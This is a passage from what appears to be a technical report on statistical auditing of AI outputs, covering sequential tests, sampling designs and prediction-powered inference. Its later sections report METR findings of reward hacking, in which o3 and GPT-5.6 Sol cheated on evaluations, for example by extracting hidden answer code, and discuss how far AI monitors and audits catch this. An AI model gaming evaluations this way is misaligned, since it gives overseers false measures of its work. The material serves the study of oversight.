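Testing the pooled total of all checks each week reduces the problem, because successive totals share most of their data, but does not remove it. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), testing a clinical trial's accumulating data ten times raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to nearly 20%. More tests raise it further. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a simulation in which six equally good models answered 2,000 questions and were compared 200 times along the way. The standard methods wrongly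 ranked some model above another in 30% to 51% of runs, instead of the intended 5%. With a single planned comparison, their error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. If testing continues forever, a fixed threshold is certain to produce a false warning eventually.

One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. McPherson calculated that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. This suits a clinical trial with a planned end better than a model that stays in use indefinitely.

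A confidence sequence lets the developer look at the results after every check and stop whenever the answer is clear, without planning the looks in advance. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time at one fixed sample size. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains it (*Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*, 2022). Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, according to *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026). In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues built versions that need few assumptions about the data and whose widths still shrink to zero.

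One way to build such a test is to treat it as a betting game. Suppose a developer wants a warning if the hidden error rate rises from 1.2% to 2.4%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1, which doubles with each hidden error and is multiplied by 0.976/0.988, or about 0.988, with each clean check. At an error rate of 1.2%, the bet is fair, because 0.012 × 2 + 0.988 × (0.976/0.988) = 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal guarantee behind such monitoring.

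The developer issues a warning when the gambler reaches $20. If the rate never changes, the chance of a false warning is at most 5% over the model's whole life, even if someone looks at the gambler's total after every check. If the rate was already 2.4% at the start, the gambler reaches $20 after about 700 checks on average, or seven weeks.

To get an interval instead of a warning, the developer runs a bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates against which no gambler has reached $20. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds such a procedure for work that AI judges have already graded. For each item, the procedure collects the judges' verdicts, sets a probability of requesting a human label, and randomly decides whether to request one. The developer specifies the average share of items to audit and a target interval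 width.

A sequential test usually needs a larger sample than an ordinary test with one planned look, though in *Rank Confidence Sequences* the difference at a planned look was small. With the rule of three, repeated looks don't require a larger sample as long as the audit finds no errors. If the true rate is r, the bound first falls below r after about 3/r clean checks, and the chance of getting that far without an error is 5%. Looking earlier or more often doesn't change that chance. But if the developer finds one error, keeps checking and later uses the one-error bound from the table, the total chance that a bound is too low rises to about 7.6%.

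A single bet is slow to catch a change that comes late. While the rate stays at 1.2%, the gambler typically loses money, and after a quiet year of 5,200 checks the $1 has shrunk to a few billionths of a dollar. If the rate then doubled, the warning would take about 48 weeks instead of seven. The developer can avoid this by opening a new bet every month and issuing a warning when any of them reaches $20. The guarantee then applies to the time between false warnings. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses confidence sets with different starting dates to monitor models that predict mortgage risk. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false warning is at least 20 months at a 5% error level. A team that monitors many models would want a stricter level, since with 20 models it could get a false warning every month.

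### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible number of checks could confirm it. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the best-known such requirement is that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing to such a level would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years. Ten copies would take 114,000 years, and ten thousand copies 114 years. A single failure is also weak evidence of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95%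 confidence that the rate is low enough requires 30 billion hours without any failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid the testing by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

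Butler and Finelli then examined redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence requires testing for joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures the engineers wanted to avoid testing for. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

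The same problem affects a developer who hopes that several AI judges will rarely all miss the same error. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that errors were substantially correlated across more than 350 language models, including models from different companies.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, which weakens the part of the argument about machine time. A million simulated copies could accumulate 10 billion hours in a little over a year. But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. With AI outputs, that decision is the gold label. Showing that fewer than one output in a billion is a hidden error would take 3 billion checks without finding an error, or 750,000 years of a specialist's time.

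### A reply from aircraft certification

Regulators do approve aircraft software, and airliners have flown safely on it for decades. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of how this can be reasonable. Under DO-178C, an aviation software standard, the most critical software has to meet 71 objectives, largely through examination of its requirements, specifications and code. Rushby and colleagues don't expect this work to turn up faults, but they argue that it gives regulators confidence that the software contains no fault capable of causing a catastrophe. If p is the probability that it has no such fault, and f is its chance of failing on each flight if it does have one, the chance of n flights without failure is

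p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^n

The second term shrinks toward zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays fixed. Software that is 99% likely to be fault-free therefore has at least a 99% chance of completing any number of flights without failing.

Regulators also want some protection in case there is a fault. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but tests before approval provide only about a thousand. Rushby and colleagues argue that approval only has to cover the first few months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next few months with a larger fleet.

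The formula's result depends on prior confidence. Suppose a system has completed some number of flights without failure, and a regulator wants to know the chance that it will complete the same number again without failure. If the regulator was 90% sure beforehand that the system was fault-free, the chance is at least 97.4%, whatever the value of f. If the regulator instead considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, the chance is about 50%.

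The argument's weak point is the value of p. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers for it and checking how many approved systems had never failed, but their paper reports no results. The argument doesn't contradict Butler and Finelli, because the confidence comes from reviewing how the software was built, and testing alone could not supply it.

Engineers have since adapted the approach to self-driving cars, because road tests alone can't feasibly establish their reliability. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys cars in stages, and each stage without failure supports a cautious prediction for the next. Salako and Muhammad find that if a log records that a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked needlessly,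 even a cautious use of the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An audit of a cheap judge also needs to record hidden errors and false alarms separately.

For the model in the running example, p is zero, because the audit has already found hidden errors. The argument could still apply to a narrower, more serious failure that has never occurred, such as deleting a customer's records. The developer would need a good reason, apart from the clean audits, to believe that the system can't do this. One such reason could be a separate program that blocks deletion commands and is small enough for engineers to review line by line.

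## Choosing which outputs to check

The sample sizes in the previous section apply when every output has the same chance of getting a gold label. Developers usually have information that can suggest where hidden errors lie, such as a second AI judge, a confidence score or a record of past failures. Checking a larger share of the outputs in those places finds more errors for the same money. The design of the audit affects what the developer can conclude from the results.

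| Design | What the gold labels show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | The hidden error rate of the pool, and of any group that gets enough checks | Most checks land on good outputs |
| Stratified sample | The rate of the pool and of each stratum | The developer must define the groups in advance and check some outputs in each |
| Sampling in proportion to a score | The rate of the pool, after weighting | One error with a tiny chance of selection can dominate the estimate |
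| Checking only flagged outputs | How many flagged outputs are bad | No information about the rest |

A stratum is a group of outputs that the developer defines before sampling and samples at its own rate.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

A sample that favors suspicious outputs contains too many errors, so its raw error rate is too high. To correct this, the developer counts each error by the inverse of its chance of selection. An error that had a one in 150 chance of entering the sample counts as 150 errors:

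estimated hidden errors = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the hidden errors found

This estimate is unbiased. An error with selection chance π adds 1/π to the total if the developer checks it and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds π × 1/π = 1. The scores used to set these chances affect only the estimate's precision, so poor scores don't bias it.

The argument fails for an output that has no chance of selection, because that output never adds to the total and no weight can correct for that. If 2,000 of the 12,000 hidden errors in the running example have no chance of selection, the estimate will average 10,000 however many gold labels the developer buys.

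The developer must also know each output's chance of being selected. An expert who picks outputs by intuition may find many errors, but nobody can calculate how likely the expert was to pick each one, so the developer can't weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

### A worked example with two strata

Hidden errors can only be among the 950,000 outputs the judge passed, so the developer uses all 1,000 gold labels there. Suppose a second judge scores these outputs. It marks 50,000 as doubtful, and 10,000 of them (20%) are hidden errors. It marks the other 900,000 as confident passes, and 2,000 of them (0.22%) are hidden errors.

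With a simple random sample of 1,000 passes, the estimated number of hidden errors has a standard error of 3,355. A 95% interval around the true 12,000 therefore runs from about 5,400 to 18,600. The sample contains about 53 doubtful outputs and 947 confident ones, and much of the variation in the estimate comes from the number of errors found among the doubtful ones.

In a stratified sample, the developer multiplies the share of bad outputs found in each stratum by the size of that stratum, then adds the results. The variance of the total is the sum of

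size² × p(1 − p) / n

over the strata, where p is a stratum's hidden error rate and n is the number of gold labels it gets. The split that minimizes this sum is the Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)).

The standard deviation is 0.40 for doubtful outputs and 0.047 for confident ones. Multiplying each by the size of its stratum gives 20,000 and about 42,400. Dividing the labels in that proportion gives 321 to the doubtful stratum and 679 to the confident one. The standard error falls to 1,973, and the interval narrows to about 8,100 to 15,900. A simple random sample would need about 2,900 labels to match this precision.

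The confident stratum holds only a sixth of the errors, but it gets two-thirds of the labels because it is 18 times as large as the doubtful stratum. Even so, a doubtful output is 8.5 times as likely to be checked as a confident one. Each error found in the doubtful stratum therefore represents 156 errors in the pool, and each one found in the confident stratum represents 1,325. Without these weights, the roughly 66 errors in the sample would give an estimate of 62,000 hidden errors, five times too many.

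| Labels for doubtful / confident outputs | Standard error (hidden errors) |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3,355 |
| 53 / 947, in proportion to size | 3,073 |
| 321 / 679, Neyman | 1,973 |
| 500 / 500 | 2,096 |
| 900 / 100 | 4,290 |
| 990 / 10 | 13,417 |

The Neyman split depends on the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so the developer has to guess them. A moderately wrong guess raises the standard error only slightly. If the developer thought the confident stratum held 200 errors instead of 2,000, the split would be 599 and 401, and the standard error would rise to about 2,270. With a guess of 20 errors, though, the split would be 825 and 175, and almost all the gain over simple random sampling would disappear. An equal split requires no guess and is only 6% worse than the best split.

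### Starving the confident group

One check in five finds an error in the doubtful stratum, so an audit with 990 labels there and 10 among the confident outputs would find about 198 hidden errors, three times as many as with the Neyman split. But its estimate would be four times less precise than one from a simple random sample.

In about 98% of such audits, all 10 confident outputs are correct. The estimate is then about 10,000, and the textbook formula gives an interval of roughly 8,750 to 11,250, which excludes the true 12,000. In the other 2%, one of the 10 outputs is a hidden error, which counts as 90,000 errors and raises the estimate to about 100,000. The estimates average out to the true value, but no single audit gives an estimate close to it with a margin of error that reflects the real uncertainty.

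The 10 checks would also probably not reveal that the second judge was unreliable. If the confident stratum held 9,000 errors instead of 2,000, they would still find no errors 90% of the time. With 679 checks, the developer would expect to find about seven errors and would almost certainly find at least one.

Even under the Neyman split, the 679 labels in the confident stratum contain only 1.5 errors on average, and in 22% of audits they contain none. When an audit finds none, the developer should report the rule-of-three bound for the stratum, 3/679 or 0.44%, which allows up to about 4,000 hidden errors among the confident outputs. A developer who mainly needs to know whether the second judge can be trusted should give this stratum more labels than its Neyman share.

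### Giving every output its own chance

Two strata use a score crudely, because all doubtful outputs get the same chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every output its own. A model predicts the gold label for each output, and its uncertainty sets the chance that an expert checks it. The estimate is the average over the whole pool of

prediction + (gold label − prediction) / chance of selection

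where the second term appears only for outputs that the developer checks. If every output has the same chance, this is ordinary PPI.

Let e be the typical size of the model's error on an output and π the output's chance of selection. The part of the variance that depends on the sampling is the average of e²/π. A small increase in π lowers this term in proportion to e²/π². For a fixed budget, the term is smallest when this reduction is the same for every output, since otherwise the developer could lower it further by moving checks to outputs where the reduction is larger. The best π is therefore proportional to e. If the model in the example predicted a 20% chance of error for doubtful outputs and 0.22% for confident ones, e would be 0.40 and 0.047, and this rule would give the Neyman split.

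Nobody knows e in advance, so it has to be estimated. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use twice the smaller of the two predicted probabilities, which is 1 when the model is undecided and 0 when it is certain. For numerical labels, they train a second model on past data to predict the size of the first model's errors.

A model can be confident and wrong. Suppose the second judge's scores give each of the 900,000 confident outputs a one in a million chance of selection. A hidden error sampled from them would then count as a million errors, and the standard error of the estimated total would be about 45,000. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the score-based chance with a uniform one. If half of the budget goes to uniform sampling, every passed output has at least a one in 1,900 chance of selection, and the standard error falls to about 2,200. This is close to the best possible result, even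 though the scores for the confident stratum were useless.

In their experiments, active sampling needed fewer gold labels than PPI with uniform sampling to get intervals of the same width. The reduction was around 25% in a survey about politicians' messaging, over 60% in an estimate of how income varies with age, and 20% to 25% in a study of protein structure. Compared with using gold labels alone, the reduction was 70% to 85% or more, but most of that comes from the predictions, which PPI also uses.

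These experiments mostly used models trained on plenty of relevant data. When Zrnic and Candès trained a model on only 10 survey responses, active sampling could do worse than uniform sampling. Updating the model after every 100 new responses fixed this, and active sampling then needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

### Protecting against overconfident scores

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show that this danger arises with language models. They used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence levels for political bias in articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. Sampling in proportion to the model's uncertainty often produced very wide intervals, because GPT-4o was overconfident and some of its mistakes were very unlikely to be selected.

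Their remedy is to mix the score-based rule with uniform sampling. The developer first collects some gold labels to learn where the model goes wrong, then picks the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. Because those early labels may misrepresent the errors, the developer assumes the error estimates could be off by a set amount and minimizes the worst-case variance. This moves the sampling toward uniform when the scores are poor.

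Across the three tasks, the robust method was essentially never worse than either extreme, and sometimes much better than both. The theoretical guarantee holds for large samples with a good estimate of the best mixture. Li and colleagues warn that a poor choice of the allowance for error can make the sampling too uniform or not uniform enough. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès call the original framework brittle when uncertainty scores are noisy. Their method learns the sampling rule by searching a family of smooth rules for the one that gives the lowest variance.

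### Stratified PPI

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, sort outputs into ten equal strata by the judge's score and apply PPI's correction within each one. Each stratum has its own weight λ, so the estimate can rely on the judge where it is accurate and mostly ignore it elsewhere.

Fisch and colleagues prove that if each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of PPI++ without strata. The variances are equal only if neither the average gold label nor the average judge score differs between strata. A better split gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of gold label − λ × judge score. This is the Neyman allocation again, applied to the judge's errors instead of the gold labels.

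The developer can guess that standard deviation from the judge's confidence. If the guess is wrong, the intervals become wider but remain valid in large samples. The intervals are valid only if every stratum gets a share of the labels.

On a dataset of document summaries, 300 human ratings with this method gave intervals about as wide as 600 human ratings alone. PPI++ made the intervals up to about 10% narrower than human ratings alone, and the stratified method made them up to about 20% narrower. On a question-answering dataset, the largest reductions were about 20% and 30%.

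### Measured against a plain stratified sample

Most of these comparisons use uniform sampling as the baseline, but a developer with a score can also use it to draw an ordinary stratified sample. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the newer methods improve on stratified sampling by replaying audits on data that people had already fully labeled. Three datasets recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A fourth, AttributedQA, recorded whether the documents cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers.

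The baseline method divided the outputs into ten strata by automatic score, allocated human labels in proportion to stratum size, and averaged those labels with no correction. In the main tests, the labels covered a quarter of each pool. Sampling without the score strata raised the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by 7% to 62% on the preference data, and more than doubled it for at least ten of the 19 systems.

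After stratification, PPI-style corrections reduced the error by only another 1% to 5.3%, even with the best possible weights, which a developer could not know. Stratifying had already used most of the information in the scores.

Unequal splits could change the error much more, for better or worse. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to decide where labels should go, as Fisch and colleagues do. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, all the answers within each of the five lowest-scoring strata had the same human verdict, so moving labels elsewhere helped. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were almost 1, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to five, but people found support for only 77% of its answers.

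Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. A developer who uses a judge's confidence to allocate labels should therefore make its probabilities less extreme first.

In the same test, a version of the robust active sampling method of Li and colleagues beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the plain stratified sample for only four. A version of the original active method beat the stratified sample for seven. The robust method controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over its budget in about 48% of runs.

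An unequal split helps more in the running example because 5% of the passed outputs contain 83% of the hidden errors. Proportional sampling allocates only 53 checks to those outputs, and the Neyman split has 59% lower variance than proportional sampling. This reduction depends on the second judge's doubtful ratings being very informative, which the developer can verify only by checking both strata. An equal split between the doubtful and confident strata is a reasonable first audit, and the developer can use its results to set the split for the next one.

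### Learning the split during the audit

A developer can also spend part of the budget on a pilot and use the results to allocate the rest, but averaging the pilot labels with the later ones biases the estimated error rate downward. If the pilot in one stratum happens to contain no errors, the developer concludes that the stratum is safe and buys few further labels there, so the pilot result keeps most of its weight in the average. If the pilot happens to contain too many errors, the developer buys more labels, which dilute the pilot result. Pilots that contain too few errors by chance are common when errors are rare.

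Liu and colleagues found that pooling the labels this way produced a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. They also tried an unbiased estimator, which counts the pilot outputs as they are and estimates the rest of each stratum from the later labels alone. With learned splits, this estimator was less accurate than the plain stratified sample for all 19 systems.

Averaging the learned split with one based on scores alone worked better. With pooled labels, the averaged split beat the score-based split for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, averaging helped in only one of eight tests. A pilot is more useful for planning the next audit, because the developer can leave the pilot's labels out of the new estimate.

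A split that gives more accurate estimates for most systems can still be worse for choosing the best one. With 250 labels for each of the 19 systems, the score-based split identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the proportional split, even though the score-based split was more accurate for most systems. An error in estimating one of the top few systems affects that choice more than better estimates of the rest.

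### Too many strata

Finer strata separate outputs better but leave fewer labels in each. Liu and colleagues divided 100 labels among 40 strata, ten score groups for each of four kinds of task, and 30 of the strata got only two labels. Five score groups per kind of task gave a lower error.

Estimating each kind of task separately is even harder. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) describes a method that uses gold labels from the other tasks to learn how the judge's scores relate to human scores. The method adjusts the judge's scores for the task being estimated, then corrects the result with that task's own labels. The estimate stays valid even if the tasks are unrelated, because the last step uses only labels from the task being estimated.

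They prove that rescaling or shifting the scores gains nothing over PPI++ in large samples, because λ already does this. The method can help only when the relationship between the scores and the gold labels is curved. A pass-or-fail verdict takes only two values, and any adjustment of two values amounts to a shift and a rescaling, so the method can help only with judges that give graded scores.

### What targeted audits leave out

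Some audits check only the outputs that look worst. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It chose problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

The audit found flawed tests in about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark has flawed tests. It doesn't support applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 problems, which would give 297. Overly strict tests make models fail, so they should be more common among the problems that models often fail than among the other 362. The audit gives no upper limit on the number of flawed problems among those 362.

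The flaws it found produce false alarms, not hidden errors, which are more likely on problems that models seem to solve.

The targeting suited OpenAI's purpose of deciding whether the benchmark still measured coding ability. Strong models differ mainly on the problems they sometimes fail, so faults there matter most. OpenAI would have learned much more about the benchmark as a whole by also checking a small random sample of the other 362 problems. If it had checked 30 of them and found no flaws, the 95% upper bound would have been about 33 flawed problems among the 362, for a total between 16% and 23% of the benchmark.

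A 2025 pilot by METR and OpenAI included a very small sample of this kind. In the pilot, described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier that read a task and the model's reasoning and answer, then rated how likely they were to contain reward hacking. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 queries that METR had sent to OpenAI's o3 model, then gave METR the 15 with the highest ratings and 10 chosen at random from the rest.

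METR reviewed the flagged cases by hand and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. This is good evidence that the classifier's highest ratings are reliable, but it doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed. METR doesn't report the results for the 10 random cases. If none of them involved hacking, the 95% upper bound on the hacking rate among the other 2,737 queries would still be 26%, or about 700 queries. Reducing that bound to 1% would take about 300 random cases without any hacking.

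METR had also compared two ways of flagging suspicious runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a set of research tasks. One looked for unusually high scores, and the other used an AI monitor. Both methods found the same two cases of hacking. The monitor found two more, and the score check found one more.

Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals they have missed. The monitor found two of the three cases that the high scores revealed, which suggests that it catches about two-thirds of all cases. Since it found four, there would be about six in total, including one that both methods missed. But this estimate assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. The overlap would not reveal subtle cheating that earns an ordinary score and also gets past the monitor. METR says that its counts may be significant underestimates.

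### Spot checks as incentives

Random checks can also change how raters behave. A crowd worker who passes every output without reading it saves effort and is usually right, because most outputs are good. A developer can make careful work pay by checking some verdicts against gold labels and imposing a penalty, such as a lost bonus, for each wrong one. Careful work is worthwhile for the rater if

check probability × penalty × (error rate when careless − error rate when careful) ≥ cost of effort

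Suppose careful review costs a rater $2 of effort per output. A rater who passes everything is wrong on 6% of outputs, and one who is as accurate as the judge in the running example is wrong on 1.4%. The difference is 4.6 points, so the check probability times the penalty must be at least $2 / 0.046, or about $43. If the developer checks one verdict in ten, the penalty has to be about $435, far more than a crowd worker earns for the task.

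With 1,000 checks in a million outputs, the penalty would have to be about $43,500. An audit of that size still measures the error rate well, but it gives raters almost no reason to be careful, because the incentive depends on the share of verdicts the developer checks.

The developer can strengthen the incentive by adding outputs with known gold labels to the rater's queue. If one output in ten is a test and half of the test outputs are bad, a careless rater is wrong on 50% of the tests and a careful one on about 10%. The required penalty falls to about $50. Careful raters would still lose about 50 cents per output on average through honest mistakes, so the developer has to pay them more. The known bad outputs must also resemble real hidden errors, or raters will learn to look only for obvious mistakes.

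Another approach, peer prediction, needs no gold labels. It pays raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that such schemes fail when raters can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe. For example, if everyone approves polished answers and rejects clumsy ones, the raters agree with one another without judging whether the answers are correct.

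They then compared adding occasional checks by a trusted evaluator to peer prediction with a simpler scheme. The simpler scheme pays a rater for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on the outputs the evaluator checks, and a fixed amount for the rest. It gave stronger guarantees of honest effort with fewer trusted checks than a large class of peer-prediction schemes did. Unlike fixed pay, paying raters to agree with one another gives them a reason to coordinate, which the trusted checks then have to outweigh.

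The result is theoretical and assumes that raters respond to pay as the model predicts. It also doesn't apply to automated tests or to an AI judge that the developer has finished training, because neither responds to a penalty.

For human raters, which verdicts the developer checks matters as much as how many. If the developer rechecks only the outputs that raters fail, a rater who passes everything never risks a penalty, and raters who notice this will stop failing outputs. Every passed output therefore needs some chance of being checked, and raters must not be able to predict which ones the developer will choose.

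## When errors cluster in inputs that audits rarely sample

Clustering does not change the chance that a random check finds a hidden error. If 1,000 of a million outputs are hidden errors, each check has a 0.1% chance of finding one, even if all 1,000 come from requests about the same tax form. A simple random sample of all outputs therefore bounds the average error rate. But it gives much less information about any particular kind of input, and the average can mislead a developer when the kind of input matters.

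A cluster is a small set of inputs that contains a large share of the errors, whether or not anyone has identified it. Clusters form because a weakness in the model or the judge tends to affect all similar requests.

### One bad task type

The earlier judge raises no false alarms and misses 1,000 bad outputs in a million. Suppose that all 1,000 come from requests to fill in tax forms, which make up 2,000 requests, or 0.2% of traffic, and that half of the tax forms are wrong.

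If tax forms make up 0.2% of outputs, a random audit of 500 outputs contains one tax form on average and none 37% of the time (0.998^500). If half of the tax forms contain hidden errors and no other outputs do, the audit finds no errors 61% of the time, the same as if those errors were spread evenly across all outputs. The 0.6% upper bound from a clean audit still holds for the overall error rate, but a task type that makes up less than 0.6% of traffic could fail every time without exceeding it.

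A specialist could gold-label 15 tax forms in less than a day, and the chance of finding no errors would be about 1 in 33,000. Labeling only five would find at least one error 97% of the time, while a random sample of the whole pool would need about 3,500 items to do as well.

Most of that advantage comes from knowing which inputs to check. Suppose the developer has sorted the traffic into 500 task types of equal size and doesn't know which one is bad. Checking five outputs of each type takes 2,500 gold labels and finds an error 97% of the time. The same number of random checks finds one 92% of the time, so sorting helps very little. It helps much more when there are fewer types and most of them are large. With 100 types, checking five outputs of each takes 500 gold labels and finds an error 97% of the time, compared with 39% for 500 random checks.

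### Cheating on particular tasks

METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 show how unevenly a real failure can be distributed across tasks. METR counted the runs in which the model tried to cheat on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks.

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: Number List Steganography | 18 | 6 |
| HCAST: File Recovery | 6 | 2 |
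| HCAST: all other tasks | 1,063 | 0 |
| RE-Bench: Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 |
| RE-Bench: Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 28 | 12 |
| RE-Bench: Optimize a Kernel | 24 | 6 |
| RE-Bench: all other tasks | 55 | 0 |

Across HCAST, 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) involved cheating, and all eight came from two task families with 24 runs between them. A random check of 50 HCAST runs would have found no cheating about 69% of the time, and about a third of such checks would have included no runs from either family. On RE-Bench, where 39 of 128 runs (30%) involved cheating, a random check of ten runs would have found at least one case about 98% of the time.

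METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran with different supporting software. A developer who had audited only HCAST could not have predicted the RE-Bench rate from the HCAST average.

The zeros in the table may be undercounts. On RE-Bench, METR inspected every run only in the three task families where it had already found cheating among high-scoring runs. This revealed far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not earned high scores. The other 55 runs may include such failed attempts, but these would not be hidden errors, since the scorer did not reward them. The figures are also for an earlier version of o3.

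On one task where cheating was common, rewording the instructions made little difference. METR gave o3 the Optimize LLM Foundry task 20 times with each of five prompts and recorded how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. The share was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with an added request not to cheat and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Telling the model that its work would help Alzheimer's research lowered the share only to 70%, two runs fewer than with the original prompt.

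More recent evidence suggests that cheating still concentrates in difficult work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that cheated, sometimes by hacking the evaluation, in some of their apparently successful runs on tasks that take people a long time. It concludes that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) similarly suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or cannot take an easier path. If so, the easy tasks that make up most of a random sample would be the least likely to reveal cheating.

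Cheating rates also differ widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that range from an 11% probability of cheating for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. These figures aren't comparable with the o3 rates because CheatBench measures cheating differently from METR, but they are another reason not to apply one model's average to another.

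In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the OpenAI model can complete half the time. Cheating made this nearly impossible, because the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

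| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The interval in the last row is wide because excluding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on those tasks. Excluding the runs removes the tasks where the problem was worst, even though it seems cautious because nobody has to decide whether those runs succeeded.

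### When the sampling list leaves out the cluster

A developer draws an audit sample from a list of outputs, usually a log. Suppose a model fills out tax forms, and all the incorrect forms come from a customer whose contract forbids storing its data. Those forms are not in the log, so the audit will estimate an error rate of zero no matter how many gold labels the developer buys.

The developer can still bound the overall rate by assuming the worst about the missing outputs. If the list covers a share s of all traffic, then

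upper bound on the overall rate = s × upper bound on the list + (1 − s)

If 500 checks find no errors on a list that covers 99.8% of traffic, the bound is 0.6% + 0.2% = 0.8%. If the list covers only 95%, the bound is 5.6%, and more checks from the list can't bring it below 5%. The share of traffic a list covers is often easy to find, because a developer who can't store what a customer wrote may still be able to count the customer's requests.

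The list of outputs an audit samples from is harder to correct when an output's chance of being on it depends on whether the output is bad. During METR's experiment with reworded prompts, OpenAI occasionally flagged a prompt as a violation of its usage policy, and METR ran the prompt again. METR notes that if OpenAI flagged runs more often when the model was cheating, the reported rates are too low. Suppose a model cheats in 80% of runs and a filter blocks half of the cheating runs and none of the honest ones. The cheating rate among the remaining runs is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. The developer could see from the share of blocked runs that the estimate might be wrong, but not by how much.

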